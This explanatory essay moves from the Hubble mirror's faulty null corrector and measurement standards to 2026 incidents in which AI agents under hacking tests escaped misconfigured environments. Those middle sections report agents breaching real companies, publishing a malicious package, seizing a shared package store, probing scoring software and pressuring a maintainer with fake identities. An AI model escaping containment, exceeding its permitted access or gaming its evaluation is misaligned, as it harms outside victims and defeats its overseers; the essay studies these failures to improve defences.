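NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 with a main mirror that had the wrong shape. The telescope should have concentrated 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but it spread that light over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the fault to a piece of test equipment that the mirror's maker, Perkin-Elmer, had set up incorrectly about a decade earlier.

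A spherical mirror is easy to make and test but gives poor images. Hubble's mirror had to depart slightly from a sphere, which made its shape hard to measure. Opticians test such a mirror with a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that reshapes the test light so that a correct mirror looks spherical. They polish away glass until the light pattern looks right, so any error in the corrector ends up in the mirror.

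Perkin-Elmer's reflective null corrector consisted of two small mirrors and a lens. The distances between them had to be correct to within 10 micrometres, but the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the tolerance. The corrector's assembly records were missing, so the board inferred the most likely cause from the equipment.

Technicians positioned the lens using a metal measuring rod of known length with a polished end. They focused a beam of light on that end and watched the interference pattern as the light came back. A cap with a small hole fitted over the rod to keep the beam centred. Some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away next to the hole. The beam apparently bounced off the bare metal there, 1.3 millimetres above the rod's end, and the operator mistook this reflection for the one from the rod. When the board repeated the measurement in 1990, it found the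 mistake "quite easy, even probable".

The adjusting screws then could not move the lens far enough to reach the position that the rod indicated, so someone put spacers under it. Even to someone who knows no optics, a part that suddenly doesn't fit is a good reason to question the measurement. The change should have gone to a formal review. A NASA representative remembered approving one, but the board found no document.

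Perkin-Elmer finished polishing in 1981. The mirror matched the template more closely than the contract demanded, and the template was wrong.

### Evidence that nobody had to resolve

Two other instruments showed the error at the time. An inverse null corrector imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, so any distortion in its pattern had to come from the test equipment. Perkin-Elmer used this corrector to align the apparatus whenever it tested the mirror, and a distortion appeared every time. A refractive null corrector, built only from lenses, also showed a distorted mirror when technicians used it for a separate measurement in May 1981.

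The engineers blamed the inverse corrector's pattern on badly spaced lenses inside that instrument, and they considered the refractive corrector too imprecise to matter. They called only the reflective corrector "certified", but nobody had defined the term, and the board found no record that anyone had certified that corrector.

A simple comparison would have shown that these explanations could not be right. The mirror's error was about 0.4 of a wavelength of the test light. The board calculated that the refractive corrector was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse corrector to 0.14. The disagreement was about twenty times what the refractive corrector's inaccuracy could explain, and about three times what the inverse corrector's could. Both instruments were easily precise enough to reject the finished mirror, although neither was precise enough to approve it.

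Perkin-Elmer and NASA seem to have missed this distinction more generally. They planned no full test of the assembled telescope because it would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, but a much cheaper test could have found an error of this size. Perkin-Elmer's own review team recommended one in 1981 to uncover "some gross error such as an incorrect null corrector", according to *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* by George Rodney, NASA's head of safety and quality and a member of the investigation board. Rodney found no sign that anyone carried out the recommendation.

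Quality staff could not press the matter. Perkin-Elmer built the reflective corrector behind a door with a coded lock that only its measurement engineers could open. The company's quality manager told investigators he did not know of the work until the device moved to the test chamber. NASA had one quality representative for two sites that worked around the clock, and his superior told him to leave the measurement area to NASA's engineers. Rodney gives secrecy as the apparent reason for excluding the company's quality staff, but adds that their manager held the necessary clearances, which leaves fear of delay as the remaining explanation. Until 1982 the quality manager also reported to the project manager, who was responsible for the schedule.

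It is unclear whether access would have helped much. Most quality staff could not have interpreted a distorted light pattern, and the test procedures mostly did not describe a correct one. But an inspector could have asked about the spacers and seen that nobody had secured the adjustment mechanism against movement. Company records show that quality staff did witness the final assembly of the refractive corrector, whose readings the engineers later disbelieved.

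NASA and Perkin-Elmer made the problem worse by classifying the reflective corrector as ordinary test equipment, which exempted it from the paperwork and reviews required for flight hardware. NASA's board thought management should have put it in a higher class because the whole mirror depended on it. How strictly test equipment is controlled should depend on what an error in it can do to the product, regardless of where the equipment ends up.

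The turnover cart and the mirror need different remedies. At Lockheed, three signatures gave the appearance of independent checks, but one actual inspection of the cart would have stopped the lift. Perkin-Elmer had independent evidence from two instruments. That evidence worried some members of the measurement team, but the head of measurement and the division manager handled their concerns inside the division. Nobody outside the division was responsible for finding out which instrument was right, and people might have disbelieved a third or fourth instrument too.

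The arithmetic can include this step. Suppose that three independent checks together detect 99.9% of errors, but the people in charge explain away three warnings in ten. The share of errors that gets through is

1 − (0.999 × 0.7) = 0.30, or 30%.

Two checks can be worse than a single check with a 10% miss rate whose warnings people always act on, if people dismiss disagreements between the two. A company that pays for a second check should decide beforehand how large a disagreement stops the work, who investigates it, and who may restart. Anyone who wants to continue because they think the other instrument is wrong should have to show the fault in it. At Perkin-Elmer, that would have meant measuring the spacing of that instrument's lenses.

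### What standards require before and after a fault

Two international standards make much of this routine. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories, and ISO 13485, whose clause 7.6 covers measuring equipment, applies to makers of medical devices. ISO 13485 has also been part of US law since 2 February 2026, when the Food and Drug Administration's revised quality rules incorporated it. A factory that makes ordinary power supplies may not have to follow either standard, but the error on its test bench, a limit of 5.52 volts that should have been 5.25, illustrates what each requirement can catch.

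ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to verify that equipment meets its requirements before putting it into service or returning it to service. For the bench, the technician could keep two units, one that gives 5.0 volts and should pass, and one that gives 5.4 volts and should fail. If the limit is wrongly set to 5.52, the bench passes both, and the technician finds the error in a minute without knowing where in the software to look. The turnover cart returned to service after the jack repair without a comparable check.

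Both standards require laboratories and manufacturers to calibrate their instruments by comparing them with references of known accuracy, normally ones that trace back to a national measurement standard. Each instrument must be marked so that users can see whether its calibration is current. Calibration would not have found the factory's error, because the voltmeter was accurate and only the stored limit was wrong. A valid calibration sticker is not evidence that the settings used with the instrument are correct.

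**Change control.** ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to authorise, document and validate changes to the software that manages their data, including configuration changes, before they take effect. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to protect equipment from adjustments that would invalidate its results, and to validate measuring software before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. A new test limit on the bench is such a change, so someone other than the technician should check it against the specification, and the technician should rerun the two reference units. The same care is appropriate for the environments in which companies test AI models, because a single network setting can change what a test does.

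When a manufacturer finds that measuring equipment does not conform, clause 7.6 requires it to assess and record whether earlier results were valid, and to take appropriate action on the equipment and any affected product. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly requires laboratories to take defective equipment out of service, examine the effect on previous work and, where necessary, inform customers and recall results. Reviewing earlier results is the duty companies have most reason to neglect, because it can reveal problems with goods they have already sold, even after they have corrected the fault in the equipment.

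The number of doubtful units depends on the date of the last good check. If the bench tests 40 units a day, the 200 faulty units the factory shipped took at least five days to test. A reference check every morning would have limited the doubtful units to one day's output, or 40. A yearly calibration would not have limited them, since it doesn't test the setting that was wrong.

How many units the company must recall or retest also depends on what the bench recorded. If the bench stored each voltage, the quality engineer can search for readings between 5.25 and 5.52 volts and recall only those units. If it stored only "pass", the company has to retest everything it shipped under the wrong limit. If nobody recorded when the limit changed, the company can't tell which units those are. The bench should therefore store the raw reading and the version of the limit file with each result.

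The investigation into Hubble's flawed mirror succeeded despite poor records because the reflective corrector used to test the mirror had stayed in place, unused and unaltered. The board could measure the corrector's 1.3-millimetre spacing error directly and calculate the mirror's true shape. Engineers then used that shape to design corrective optics, which astronauts installed in December 1993. Similarly, a company that finds a faulty configuration should save a copy before it repairs anything, so that it can still examine the error.

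### Qualifying the software that does the testing

A person who relies on an automated test tool accepts its results without repeating the work. Aircraft and car makers therefore decide how much evidence they need that the tool is reliable, a process they call tool qualification.

In aviation, the main software standard, DO-178C, requires a tool to be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. A tool that writes code for the most critical software could put an error into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1. A tool that only tests that code could fail to detect an error, and normally needs TQL-5. If the developers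 also use its results to justify skipping some other check, the level rises to TQL-4.

At TQL-5, the tool's user writes down what the tool must do in the project and shows that it does so in the environment where it will run. The user does not need the tool developer's internal records. This division of work is sensible because the user knows what depends on the tool and can test it without seeing the code. The qualification covers a stated use of a stated version, so the user has to assess the changes in any new version. That becomes difficult if the tool contains an AI model that an outside developer updates without notice.

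Although DO-330 covers only software, its reasoning shows what went wrong with the classification of Hubble's corrector. The polishers shaped the mirror according to the corrector's measurements, so the corrector could introduce errors, as a tool that writes code can, even though it looked like a device that could only fail to detect them.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, bases the tool confidence level (TCL) on two ratings. The first is tool impact, which is TI2 if a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 otherwise. The second is tool error detection, the confidence that someone or something will prevent or detect the malfunction. It is TD1 if that confidence is high, TD2 if it is medium and TD3 in all other cases.

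| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Suppose the factory starts to make power supplies for electric brakes and buys a tool that tests the brakes' control software overnight. The brakes fall under ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four safety grades. The tool could malfunction by skipping a test and reporting it as passed. An error in the brake software could then go unnoticed, so the tool is TI2.

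The second answer depends on how the factory uses the tool. If engineers read only the summary in the morning, nothing would reveal a skipped test, so the answer is TD3, which gives TCL3. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or using one whose maker developed it to a safety standard. It gives less weight to a good record in earlier projects. If an engineer compares a sample of the detailed logs with the summary every day, the factory might argue for TD2, which gives TCL2. If a second tool, written separately, repeats every test and an engineer investigates each difference, the factory could claim TD1, which gives TCL1, and the tool would need no qualification.

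That claim deserves suspicion because it can save months of work. Perkin-Elmer could have made it for the reflective corrector, since two separate instruments could reveal an error and both did. An assessor should accept TD1 only if the factory names the engineer who investigates differences between the tools' results, gives that engineer the power to stop a release, and can show past disagreements along with the measurements that settled them. A separately written tool also needs its own source for the limits, because two tools that read 5.52 from the same file will agree even if that value is wrong.

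## Misconfigured test environments for AI agents

The test equipment for an AI model is its evaluation environment, meaning the computers, network settings, tools and scoring software used to test it. In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI agents under test had attacked real companies and people. In some cases someone had left a connection open by mistake, an error as simple as setting the wrong limit on a factory's test bench. In others the settings were as intended, but the people who chose them had misjudged what the agents would do.

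All of these tests measured how well a model can hack. Laboratories run such tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The agent typically gets a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. With the filters off, the test environment may be the only thing that keeps the agent away from real computers.

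### An open connection at a contractor

Anthropic tests its Claude models with exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three organisations.

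Four of the six runs affected the same real company. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website, and when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked that real company and got into a database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

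The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

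The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, the records of what each model wrote and did, and that this search overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs, including the fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

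Reading transcripts is a poor way to find an open connection. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. If it had read a random 1% of them, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.06, or 6%.

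Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have revealed the fault before the first run.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to an oversight. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company has no real counterpart, but this domain was little known. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. It traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic reports that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Three faulty scenarios would suggest a problem in how the two companies set up networks rather than an isolated slip.

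Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were customers of Irregular and reported that their models had reached the internet during its tests, according to the news site The Record. Both companies blamed a misconfigured environment for the attacks that followed. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI described the same kind of coincidence, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular has not disclosed the total number of incidents.

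### A shared service at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own environment, where agents had no direct internet access, but many could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet. Many agents used the same credentials for it.

OpenAI's technical report describes how this arrangement failed in stages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. From 8 July, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym reached the internet again through other flaws, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

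Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the scoring software instead. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that software worked.

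The agents could already produce the flags, but they continued the attack because they had read that the scoring would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. It also reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

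People at OpenAI had seen much of this beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced a security tool's alarm to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline, blocked the known flaws and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it twice, and they left the agents with a shared store and impossible tasks.

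Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

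METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did. It does not cover who at OpenAI knew what, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it noted any other removal that was important to the conclusions. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on.

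### Deliberate internet access at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

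The barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It had also misconfigured some task instructions, so the exercise appeared to have no solution within its intended scope.

AISI's general network monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

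| | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | OpenAI's own tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the environment was meant to prevent | Any contact with the internet | Uncontrolled internet access; contact between separate agents | Access to AISI's other systems |
| What failed | A connection was open; a fictional name matched a real one | The assumption that a shared package store was safe | The assumption that agents would use the internet only for tools; some wrong task instructions |
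| Who configured it | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic stated that it was offline | OpenAI | AISI |
| Who noticed, and when | Anthropic, after about three months in the April case and seven in the January case | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI made the link after nine | AISI, within three days |
| Cause named | Anthropic: at first mainly operational failure, later also the models' behaviour. Irregular: mostly internet access controls | Misaligned behaviour, impossible tasks and inadequate controls | Persistent agents, hard or misdescribed tasks, open internet, no live monitoring |
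| Main changes | Isolation check before each evaluation; live monitoring; name checks before each run | Package store removed; two layers of network isolation; round-the-clock alerts | Internet access only with a stated reason; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |

### Who checks, who stops, who tells the victims

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Each had part of the knowledge needed to prevent it, since Irregular knew the network, and Anthropic knew the model's capabilities and had chosen to run it without filters. In its August rules, Anthropic asks outside testers to verify that the environment is closed before every evaluation. This is an improvement, but the builder of the environment still checks its own work. The laboratory should also test the connection, which takes minutes, and refuse to supply the model if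 the test fails. It must give contractors time for their checks too, since a contractor with two or three days to run thousands of simulations will be tempted to skip a step.

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided there wasn't enough reason to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible because a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. In a contractor's test, either party should be able to stop the run alone, but restarting it should require both.

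Anthropic's published rules for outside testers cover isolation, validation, scope and monitoring, but they do not specify who notifies the victims. The laboratory is usually best placed to do this because it has the transcripts and can tell victims what the agent took. It should not wait until it has agreed with its contractor on the cause. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying the incidents, and someone with a stolen password can do a lot of damage in that time. An outside institute that runs its own tests has the same duty. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to notify the users whom the agent had contacted.

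### How far the comparison with test equipment goes

These incidents have much in common with the accident in which a NOAA satellite fell from its turnover cart. OpenAI's package store, like the cart, was shared equipment that one group could leave in a dangerous state for the next. Anthropic's statement that the models were offline took the place of a direct check, as the old paperwork did when the test engineer read it instead of looking at the bolts. Three laboratories also relied on one contractor's set-up, so a single fault could affect all of them.

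But a satellite does not look for missing bolts. A fault in physical test equipment does harm if the product happens to meet it, whereas an agent that cannot complete its task tries one route after another and so tends to find whatever gap exists. Suppose that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 10,000 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

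1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With that many, some could encounter even a rare fault. The agents also posted what they found, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

A check against the specification would have saved the satellite and found Irregular's open connection, but it would not have found the way out of OpenAI's environment, because the flaws were in the store's software and some were unknown. Finding such flaws takes a deliberate attempt to break out, preferably by an agent as capable as the one under test.

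Agents also react to what people tell them about the equipment, whereas a cart behaves the same whatever its label says. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, so they had a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

### The model's own part

One can fairly object that the word "misconfiguration" makes the agents sound passive. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make models act as their developers intend. The models had reasoned in writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that as an explanation for their behavior. Irregular likewise argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model.

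Anthropic has since withdrawn its claims about what the models believed. It later concluded that they had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The most telling evidence comes from experiments that restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

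Anthropic acknowledges that the simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet, and the company has an interest in showing that its newer models behave better. Still, the shared environment can't easily explain such a large difference between models. AISI's results support this, since some of its agents attacked outsiders even when they had correct instructions for solving the task as intended.

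Anthropic also maintains that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline, which is almost certainly right. The open connection and the model's behaviour were both necessary. OpenAI came to a similar view, naming misaligned behaviour as a cause while rebuilding its network controls. The choice of label matters mainly because it moves the blame between organisations. "Misconfiguration" places it on whoever set up the environment, often a contractor, while "misalignment" places it on the laboratory that trained the model. Neither label makes the model accountable. A laboratory still has to explain why it released a model with a tendency to attack outsiders, and a contractor why it left a connection open.

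### A check before each run

When a laboratory sends a new model to a contractor for a hacking test, its test lead and the contractor's environment engineer could go through the following steps together and block the run until both have signed. Each step would have caught or limited at least one of the failures of 2026.

1. **Agree on what the agent may reach.** Both people write down every permitted network address and service on one sheet. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about whether the environment was online.
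2. **Test the connection from inside.** The test lead, who did not build the environment, tries to reach an outside address that the laboratory controls. If the test needs the internet, as AISI's did, she tries one permitted address and one forbidden address. She repeats this after any change to the settings.
3. **List the shared services.** For each one, the engineer checks whether it can reach the internet and whether two agents can exchange a note through it. Each run gets its own credentials. OpenAI's store would have failed on all three counts.
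4. **Search for every fictional name.** The engineer looks up company, website and software package names on the day of the run, because someone may have registered one since the last check. Irregular missed a matching website, and Mythos 5 exploited a package name that nobody had registered.
5. **Solve the task.** Someone completes it using only the permitted route and the exact instructions that the agent will get. If nobody can show that a solution exists, the agent needs a limit on its effort and a way to report that it is stuck. Both OpenAI and AISI set tasks that were impossible or looked impossible.
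6. **State the limits as instructions.** "Do not access the internet" still holds if the network settings are wrong, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false, as it did in Anthropic's tests. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone.
7. **Let the model try to get out.** It does this without internet access, inside a second sealed environment, while someone watches. This might have exposed the flaws in OpenAI's store, although a short trial can miss what thousands of agents find later.
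8. **Set off the alarm.** The engineer performs a harmless forbidden action, and the test lead times how long it takes until the run stops. At least one alarm should depend on network traffic alone. When Anthropic tried out new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, one that also read the model's reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real.
9. **Read the earlier alerts.** Before a restart, the test lead reads every alert and staff report about the environment and signs a note on how the team resolved each one. In July this would have put the reports of OpenAI's message board in front of the people who restarted the tests.
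10. **Name who stops the run and who calls the victims.** Both must be on duty for as long as the agents run, including at night and at weekends. The second person needs a way to reach security staff at outside companies, since Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its three victims when it published its report.

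## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

The checks before a run determine what an agent can access, but the agent may then take hundreds of actions within those limits, and someone has to decide which of them need a person's approval. If every action has to wait, the agent saves little time and the person soon stops reading the requests, but without any approval step nobody can refuse a bad action. Companies therefore sort actions by the harm they could do and put an approval gate before the dangerous ones. At an approval gate, the system cannot proceed until an authorised person allows it.

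### Sorting actions

How much approval an action needs depends on how severe the harm would be if it went wrong, how hard it would be to reverse, how many people or systems it would reach, and how much time there is to decide.

In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) sorts actions by stakes and reversibility and explains why the two need separate treatment. A large order that the buyer can cancel has high stakes but is easy to reverse, whereas a trivial public post under someone's name may be impossible to take back. Reach also matters, because a command that is routine on one machine can be a disaster on two thousand.

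The table sorts the actions of the agent on the factory's test bench by severity, reversibility and reach.

| Class | Which actions belong in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No approval, but a record | Minor harm, quick to undo, no effect outside the agent's own workspace | Drafting a test report |
| Approval afterwards, in batches | Modest harm that the reviewer can still undo | Correcting labels on the day's test records, before anyone uses them |
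| One approver | Serious harm, or hard to undo, but limited to one product or customer | Changing a limit in the limit file |
| Two approvers | Severe harm, impossible to undo, or far-reaching | Sending a recall notice to every customer |
| Prohibition | Catastrophic harm, or removal of the controls themselves | Widening its own permissions |

Each action should go into the strictest class that any of its properties requires. If the company averaged the scores instead, a recall notice might need only one approver because it damages no equipment, even though a mistaken notice would reach every customer within minutes.

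Time works differently from the other three properties because waiting for approval can make the harm worse. If a power supply on the bench starts to smoke, the agent should cut the power at once and tell the operator afterwards. In general, an agent should be able to stop something without approval but need approval to restart it. If an action is dangerous and too fast for a person to judge, the company has to set limits beforehand or forbid it. The company also has to decide what the agent does when the approver doesn't answer. The safe default is not to take the action, even if the agent then sits idle all night.

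People will disagree about where an action belongs. Bahidika applied a four-tier version of this scheme to 177 recorded AI incidents, using classifications by three annotators. Their agreement on the tier ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for a first sorting but leaves many borderline cases. A company should therefore write down examples for each class and put disputed actions in the stricter one. Because the sample included only incidents, it can't show how many harmless actions the tiers would have delayed.

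### Permits, keys and padlocks

Refineries and offshore platforms control dangerous maintenance with a permit to work. The permit describes the job, the hazards, the precautions and the hours it covers. The person in charge of the plant signs it, and the person in charge of the job accepts it and formally hands the plant back when the work ends.

The Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 showed the danger of handling related permits separately. The day shift on the North Sea platform had taken a safety valve off a pump that was out of service and covered the opening with a metal plate. The pump and the valve had separate work permits. When the other pump failed that night, the control room crew knew about the first pump's permit but apparently not the valve's, and they started the first pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Each permit was reasonable by itself, but the crew needed to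 see both before deciding to restart the pump. A company that runs several agents on the same systems has the same problem if each agent's requests go to a different approver.

Some organisations require two people for the most dangerous actions. US rules for nuclear weapons call for two authorised people who can each recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

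When an agent's action needs two approvers, it is important that they check it separately. Three people signed for the turnover cart under the NOAA N-Prime satellite, and none of them had looked at it. The second approver should see the request before seeing the first approver's decision.

Lockout has the best design of these precedents. The US workplace safety rule 29 CFR 1910.147 covers the servicing of machines that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect it from its energy sources, lock the switches or valves in the off position, release any stored energy, and verify that the machine is de-energized before starting work. When a crew works together, each worker puts a personal lock on a shared device and removes it on finishing, so the machine cannot start until every lock is off.

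Normally, only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may have someone else remove it, but only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the worker has left the site, make reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they start work again.

A worker who wants the machine to stay off can leave their lock in place without having to persuade a supervisor. Each worker also decides something they know first-hand, whether they are clear of the machine. Most approvals of an agent's actions lack both advantages. The approver has to actively refuse, often while colleagues wait, and usually knows less about the action than they need to judge the request. Companies could copy part of the design by letting each team that depends on a shared database hold its own lock against changes by an agent.

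### What an approver needs

Approval is a useful check only if the approver knows what the action is and what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. It attributes 105 of them partly to user review, and counts 31 cases in which the prompt gave the user too little information. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

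Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer such requests. The practitioners considered an action's scope, its risk and whether it fitted the task, but they were often unsure what the agent was doing out of sight. Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear whether an action can be reversed, and separating what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, since an agent refused one command may try another way to reach the same result.

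The approver also needs enough time to check the proposed action and enough competence to understand what they find. A minute is enough for a test engineer to compare a proposed limit with the specification, but a shift operator who has no access to the specification can only guess.

Authority to refuse does little good if the approver loses out by using it. Suppose the factory pays its test engineers a bonus for clearing backlogs. An engineer who refuses the agent's request on Thursday night loses money and annoys the production director, while a wrong approval may not come to light for months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the approver not benefit from the output and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. This is harder for an individual developer using an agent, who both approves its actions and wants the work finished.

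If any of these conditions is missing, the person who designed the approval step should answer for a bad approval at least as much as the person who gave it. An auditor can test the conditions by looking for refusals. A year without refusals might only mean that every request was sound, so the company should occasionally plant a request that deserves refusal and check whether the approver refuses it.

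### Experiments on automation bias

Even competent approvers with time and authority tend to accept what an automated system tells them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simple flight simulation in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges responded to 97% of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

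Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In a related experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although no other instrument indicated a fire. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. If an investigator asks approvers afterwards what they checked, their memories may be wrong in the same way.

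For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

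These percentages compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with none. A real system would probably also be wrong in fewer than three cases out of ten. Still, experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and the radiologists saw the suggestion before forming their own view. Asking approvers to record their own judgement before they see the system's advice, which Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, would prevent the advice from influencing that judgement, but each decision would take longer.

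Holding people accountable seems to reduce automation-bias errors, depending on what they have to answer for. In another flight-simulation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer such errors than students who answered for something else or for nothing. A company that holds approvers accountable for clearing the queue quickly should therefore not expect the same benefit.

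### Permission prompts for AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for users' approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do object when a request is worth reading. Many have also stopped answering prompts, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

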